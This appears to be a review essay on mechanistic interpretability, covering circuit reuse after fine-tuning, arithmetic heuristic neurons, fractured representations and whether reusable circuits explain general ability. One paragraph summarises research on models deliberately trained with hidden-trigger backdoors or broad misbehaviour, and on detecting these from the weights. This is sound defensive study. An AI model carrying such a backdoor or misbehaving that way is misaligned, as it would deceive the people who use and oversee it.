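*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the idea of circuits competing during training makes very different predictions depending on what counts as a circuit and what its environment is. The essay suggests starting instead by looking for parts of a network that training strengthens and weakens together. For OLMo3-32B, that would mean checking whether the heads that continue a series gain influence as a group at 2.19 trillion tokens and lose it again at 2.21 trillion.

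### Whether later training builds new circuits

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model, for example to follow instructions or to reason at length. Most of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning reuses what formed in pretraining rather than creating new circuits for every skill, so knowing how circuits form in pretraining probably helps explain the models people use. However, researchers have measured the reuse of neurons and representations more often than the reuse of whole circuits.

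In *Fine-Tuned Network Relies on Generic Representation to Solve Unseen Cognitive Task*, Lin trained two versions of GPT-2 on a decision-making task adapted from neuroscience, one starting from the pretrained weights and the other from scratch. The pretrained version relied heavily on its existing representations, particularly in the later layers, while the version trained from scratch developed mechanisms more specific to the task. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* similarly reports that fine-tuning on artificial tasks rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities.

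Newer models show a similar pattern at the level of neurons. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) finds only small differences in which neurons are active before and after fine-tuning in models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), a language model judged about 3% of the neurons to be specific to reasoning, both in a base model and in the version trained to reason. The figure was about 8% among features trained to capture only the difference between the two models, so the training evidently changed something that a count of neuron types was too coarse to show.

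In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their base versions one neuron at a time, which is possible because researchers can read each neuron's output vector in both models. They chose models that had been deliberately given a flaw through training, such as a backdoor activated by a hidden trigger, or broad misbehaviour caused by training on a narrow task. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. They could also use the comparison to find the neurons behind the trained behaviour and to build methods that detect it from the weights.

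Fine-tuning could reuse a neuron without reusing its whole circuit. For example, the neuron that adds "John" could keep doing so while new inputs activate it. A backdoor must involve at least some change of this kind, because the base model doesn't respond to the trigger. The biography experiments also suggest rewiring, since most of the important edges changed when GPT-2 small learned a new set of people. Neuron reuse and changed edges are compatible if later training mostly keeps the existing parts and changes how strongly they affect one another. Models with a single implanted flaw may be a poor guide to ordinary fine-tuning, which changes many behaviours at once.

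When pretraining stops may affect what later training can reuse. Wen and colleagues picked two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one that did well on their tests (4.5 trillion tokens) and one that did badly (4.9 trillion), and gave both the same further training. After training on maths, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 29.8% for the later one. After general training with a few safety examples, it was also more robust to attacks that begin a harmful answer on the model's behalf (53% compared with 21%). The earlier checkpoint also generalised better than the final pretraining checkpoint, which had seen more text.

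## From reusable circuits to general intelligence: the argument

A language model can translate, write code and answer questions about history, and it copes with many prompts unlike any in its training data. One proposed explanation is that pretraining leaves the model with a stock of circuits that it can use again in new combinations. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

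1. Circuits carry out a model's behaviours.
2. Pretraining forms many circuits.
3. Models use many of these circuits in more than one task.
4. Models can combine reused circuits to solve problems unlike those in the training data.
5. Therefore, much of a model's general ability rests on reusable circuits.

Different researchers have defended different parts of this argument. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick compared the circuits for names and colours in GPT-2 medium, and suggest that a fairly small number of general building blocks might explain much of what a large model does. In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that models learn skills as discrete units, and Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal set out a theory of how larger models learn to combine more skills at once. Both theories define skills by the text a model can predict, whereas the building blocks in Merullo and colleagues' work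 are particular attention heads. Combining these parts into one argument also requires assuming that skills correspond to circuits.

### Circuits, skills and reuse

The evidence for circuits is good for narrow behaviours. For example, about 200 neurons are enough for Llama 3.1 8B to choose between "does" and "do". But many behaviours may not have one circuit each. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that a model's answer comes from shifting coalitions of parallel mechanisms, which share information through the residual stream. Some mechanisms are more reliable than others, and several coalitions may each be enough for a task. The backup heads in GPT-2 small fit this description. This view is compatible with the argument from reusable circuits to general intelligence, which needs parts that are useful in several tasks, not a separate circuit for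 each behaviour. If the view is right, though, a model can reach a correct answer through a poor mechanism.

Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory of how a model could learn many separate skills while its loss falls smoothly. They rank the skills by how often the text requires them and assume that the skill at rank $n$ matters for a share of tokens proportional to $n^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If the model learns the skills in that order, the loss it could still remove after learning $n$ of them is roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, doubling the number of skills learned halves that loss.

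A smooth curve is weak evidence for discrete skills, since skills that grew gradually could also produce it. Studies of checkpoints are better evidence that pretraining forms circuits, because they locate induction heads and name movers as these appear. The premise also doesn't require a circuit's influence to stay constant during training, so it is compatible with the sudden swings in behaviour that Wen and colleagues found in OLMo3-32B.

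Reuse is harder to establish. Some heads in GPT-2 medium do similar work for names and colours, but Li and Subramani found that removing one task's circuit often harms unrelated tasks just as much. A component that every task needs may be essential to general ability even if the model doesn't combine it in new ways. The argument therefore depends mostly on its fourth premise, that models can combine what they reuse.

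### Combining skills

Arora and Goyal treat each piece of text as drawing on a small random set of skills. With 1,000 skills, there are about 8.25 trillion possible sets of five. At only 20 tokens per example, one example of each set would take 165 trillion tokens, about 11 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. A model that handles most of these sets must be combining skills, because its training data can't have included an example of each. The theory predicts that a model about ten times larger will handle sets of $2k$ skills as well as the smaller one handled sets of $k$.

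The calculation assumes that skills mix at random. In real text, some skills often occur together, and a model could do well on those combinations but fail on rare ones. The theory also doesn't describe what happens inside a model when it combines two skills.

Circuits can combine in at least two ways. One circuit's output can become another's input, as when a model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to its capital, Austin, although models often fail at this within a single forward pass. Several circuits can also work in parallel and add to the logit of the same answer. *Circuit explained*, by Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, describes how a compact transformer puts known components together in new structures. This shows that a transformer can have a circuit for combining components, but large language models may do it differently. The most detailed evidence from models pretrained on ordinary text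 concerns arithmetic, where many circuits work in parallel.

### Adding with many narrow rules

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One path estimates the sum at around 92, and the other computes the last digit, 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger collection of such rules in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. The test problems were short, such as "226 − 68 =", and each number was a single token. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to answer correctly, and 91% of those neurons followed a simple rule. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions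 with a result between 150 and 180. Others respond to remainders, digit patterns, or numbers in a certain range.

None of these rules identifies the answer alone, but a few of them together can. In the following invented example for 226 − 68, each rule adds 5 to the logit of every number that fits it.

| Rule | 158 | 152 | 188 | 163 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 179 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
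| The result is even | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Dividing the result by 3 leaves 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Dividing the result by 5 leaves 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 15 | 10 |

Only 158 fits all four rules. If the possible answers are the numbers from 0 to 999, it has a probability of 0.78. Without the last rule, 158 ties with 152, 164, 170 and 176, and its probability falls below 0.2. A neuron can apply the last rule without first computing the result, because 226 and 68 leave remainders of 1 and 3 when divided by 5, and these determine the remainder of their difference. Rules like these can give the right answer for two numbers that never occurred together in the training text.

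Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the rules matter by switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Other rules still supported the right answer, which helps explain why accuracy didn't fall further. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the problem reduced accuracy to almost zero.

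The models' mistakes did not come from having too few rules. In Llama 3 8B, more rule-following neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but they added slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit on the problems it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor memorise the answers. This counts against a single addition circuit, but it supports the idea that a model can answer a new problem by combining circuits that each cover only part of it. The rules in Pythia 6.9B also built up gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, so a broad skill like arithmetic need not appear all at once, even if each rule does.

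Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may depend on how a model reads numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports experiments with models trained on addition from scratch. When numbers took up several tokens, the models had to work out each token of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000, which is like adding hours on a 1,000-hour clock. They developed circular representations that suit this kind of sum. When each number was a single token, several strategies worked, and the representations depended on the optimiser.

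### Whether such a model possesses addition

Column addition needs only 200 cases (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry) and works for numbers of any length. Rules about results between 150 and 180 don't help with eight-digit numbers. A model's score on short sums is therefore not enough to show whether it has learned addition. It also helps to check whether the mechanism stays the same when the problem is reworded and when the numbers get longer.

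Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic problems written as symbols, Python code and short stories. They ranked the neurons separately for each format. The rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when more neurons were included. The shared neurons also tended to follow the same kinds of rule in all three formats.

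They then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the errors, including over 97% of those in addition and subtraction. The neurons therefore seem to have the same effect in every format. But these neurons are in the layers where the answer first becomes readable, so the copied activations may have contained an answer that the model had already computed in the successful run. The original errors could have started earlier, for example when the model was finding the right numbers in a story.

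*Assign and Add* (2026) reports similar sharing in a small model, which uses the same circuit to add numbers and to add variables that stand for numbers.

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) used longer numbers as a harder test, studying addition in Gemma 2 2B, which reads each digit as a separate token. Sun divided the problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each addend, from one to eight. For each type, Sun scored every edge in the model by how much removing it mattered, then compared the rankings using Spearman's $\rho$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Sun calls the average similarity between types "circuit stability".

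At a threshold of 0.6, the 64 types fell into about five families, such as problems whose numbers are the same length and problems whose first number is longer. The model was often much less accurate when a small change moved a problem into another family.

| Digits in the first number | Digits in the second number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 94% |
| 6 | 2 | 70% |
| 2 | 6 | 47% |
| 6 | 6 | 67% |
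| 6 | 7 | 22% |
| 8 | 8 | 22% |

A model with a general procedure for addition should do about equally well whichever number comes first. Gemma uses different circuits for the two orders, and when it adds a two-digit number and a six-digit number, its accuracy differs by 23 percentage points between them. This fits Sun's claim that unstable circuits are associated with poor generalisation.

However, the evidence is only a correlation, since Sun did not test whether making the circuits more similar would make the model more accurate. A stable circuit also doesn't guarantee success. Accuracy is 94% on sums of two two-digit numbers but 22% on sums of two eight-digit numbers, even though both belong to the same family.

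Whether stability is desirable depends on the task. In expressions that contain only "not", "True" and "False", parentheses don't change the answer. But Phi-1.5 used different circuits when Sun added parentheses, and its performance fell by 40%. When an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer, so different circuits are appropriate. The model's performance held steady in this case. Researchers can therefore predict generalisation from stability only if they know in advance which problems should share a circuit.

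Queloz and Beckmann hold that a model understands something if it has sound circuitry for it, that circuitry is used reliably and correctly, and it controls the output. This standard doesn't require a single mechanism, so many overlapping rules could meet it. Llama 3 8B comes fairly close for numbers below 1,000, although it sometimes fails when the same calculation appears in another format. Gemma 2 2B does not meet the standard for long numbers. So a model can understand addition within a certain range, and overlapping rules are a problem mainly because they make that range hard to predict from a few correct answers.

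### Fractured representations

If a model has one set of rules for adding money and another for adding animals, it hasn't reused either set. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that this is common. They call a representation fractured if separate parts of a network represent the same concept in different contexts, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another.

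Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly selecting the ones they found interesting. A small network draws each picture by converting the coordinates of every pixel into a colour. The researchers used gradient descent, the usual training method, to teach a second network to draw a skull from the site. The two pictures look identical, but the networks work very differently. In the original network, symmetry appears in early layers, and changing a single weight can alter the height of the mouth while leaving a recognisable skull. In the second, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the picture.

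Their evidence about language models is behavioural. In three out of three trials, GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but it always counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that better answers can hide the same fracture, as the second skull does. That is a fair point, but it means correct answers can never refute the hypothesis, so testing it requires evidence from inside the model.

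For arithmetic, that evidence is mixed. Naganna and colleagues found neurons that work for arithmetic written as symbols, code and stories, which counts against complete fracture. But Sun found separate families for numbers of different lengths, which looks more like the fracture Kumar and colleagues describe.

It is also unclear how much we can infer about language models from a network that learned one picture. The skull network could succeed without a general idea of symmetry, whereas a language model encounters addition in a huge variety of texts and would benefit more from a shared mechanism. Kumar and colleagues accept that more examples might unify a fractured representation, though the examples might also just add fragments. They also worry that, because models learn arithmetic and calculus at the same time, a model may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has good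 arithmetic to reuse.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be more optimistic. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on sequences produced by five hidden processes, with each token encoding one output from each process. Each process has a three-dimensional state. Tracking every joint state takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes $5 \times 2 = 10$. Nothing in the tokens revealed that there were five processes, but the models' activations shrank to about ten dimensions during training. When the processes were not fully independent, the models still separated them at first, even though this made their predictions worse.

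This is good evidence that transformers tend to separate independent parts, at least when the data consist of such parts. Natural text is much less clearly divided, and separating two processes differs from reusing one arithmetic circuit for problems about money and problems about animals.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on division modulo 97 together with a second network that tried to compress its activations. The transformer had to solve the problems and also make its activations easy to compress, which favours regular patterns. It typically generalised to new problems in about a twelfth as many steps as a transformer with only the standard penalty on large weights. The result supports the view of Kumar and colleagues that ordinary training doesn't readily find the most regular solution, although a small model trained on one kind of arithmetic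 may not be typical.

Fracture would limit a model's ability to combine circuits without eliminating it. The model could still combine whichever fragment the context activates with other circuits, but an improvement to its arithmetic in one subject might not carry over to another.

### Models as tables of shallow circuits

A more sweeping objection is that language models are essentially huge look-up tables. According to *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an unfinished draft, a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. Its example is "chmess", which is chess with slightly altered rules. A person who plays chess well should play chmess nearly as well, but a language model should be far worse at chmess than at chess.

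However, the theory makes an exception for rare tasks that a model can divide into common ones. Few people have asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but each half of the request is ordinary. Allowing this exception means accepting much of the fourth premise. It is still disputed how far models can break down a problem whose parts are less obvious. The theory also needs a way to decide in advance which tasks are "sufficiently similar". If people judge similarity only after seeing whether a model succeeds, no result can count against the theory.

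In another version of this view, the table holds shallow circuits instead of answers. A model with 32 layers can carry out only a limited number of steps in one pass, so none of its circuits can be a long program. The model may seem to be reasoning when it is only calling up one short routine after another.

That description may well be accurate, but the resulting behaviour needn't be narrow. A table of answers for adding two 50-digit numbers would need $10^{100}$ entries. A model that writes the answer one column at a time, keeping track of the carry, needs only the 200 cases of column addition and about 50 steps. As with two-hop questions, writing out each step gives the model another pass through its layers, so the whole calculation isn't limited to the depth of one pass.

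*Against LLM Reductionism* argues that calling a model "just" a look-up table suggests it can't handle anything unlike its training data, and that this further claim needs its own evidence.

The column method works only if the model selects the right routine at every step. Sun found that having Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B write out their reasoning made their circuits more consistent and their answers more accurate on questions about sport. But Sun divided the questions into groups at random, so the result doesn't show whether the circuits would stay consistent on a new kind of question.

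### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can apply what they know in an unusual setting. The models had to write simple programs in Brainf\*\*k, which has only eight commands, and Befunge, whose programs run along paths on a two-dimensional grid. The prompt explained each language's rules and gave examples. The models could easily write such programs in Python, so failure in these languages would suggest that their ability depends on familiar code.

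| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brainf\*\*k: print a two-letter word (ten examples) | 13% | 65% |
| Brainf\*\*k: copy five characters | 0% | 95% |
| Brainf\*\*k: sort five items | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word (ten examples) | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: calculate a factorial | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: list Fibonacci numbers | 0% | 0% |

Han and colleagues argue that models learn reasoning that is too closely tied to knowledge. A model that learns to predict the next token can often succeed by learning which words occur together rather than the procedure behind the text. They suspect that later training can't fully undo this and propose using rewards from the start to teach models to reason.

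The scores are strong evidence that these models did not transfer their programming ability well, but weaker evidence about why. To print "K" in Brainf\*\*k, for example, a program has to count up to 75, the character's code, so a model may fail by miscounting even if it can do the rest of the task.

OpenAI used rewards to train o1 to reason at length, and o1 copied text almost perfectly where GPT-4o failed every time. Pretraining may therefore leave a model with circuits that it can't combine reliably until later training teaches it how. But o1 also writes far more before it answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra writing from that of the training.

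### From combining circuits to general ability

Newer models have made the broader claims about what language models can't do look outdated. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test reasoning in unfamiliar environments. In March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he quotes ARC Prize's scores of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

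In the same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A model can't look up the proof of an open problem. The result is also hard to reconcile with a strong version of the fracture hypothesis, since Kumar and colleagues expected the damage to be greatest at the edge of human knowledge, where there is little text.

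These achievements support the claim that AI systems can solve problems unlike their training data, but they don't show that reused circuits are the reason. Developers train such systems further after pretraining and let them write long chains of reasoning. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge also guided the approach, and a proof checker could reject faulty steps.

Checking alone can make an unreliable mechanism look very capable. If a model's circuits propose a valid next step in only 10% of attempts, and a checker rejects every invalid one, the chance of finding a valid step within 50 independent attempts is $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%.

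A model uses circuits to produce every token of its written reasoning, so the two explanations are compatible. The conclusion could be true even if most of the combining happens across the written text rather than within a single pass, but it would then depend on whether the model uses the same circuits at each step as it does for familiar problems. To test this, researchers could trace the steps by which a model solves a new puzzle, remove the circuits those steps share with familiar tasks, and compare the damage with that from removing equally large circuits the steps don't use. If success on new puzzles fell much further in the first case, while simple abilities such as writing fluent sentences remained intact, the model would be relying on the shared circuits to solve new puzzles, as the argument claims.
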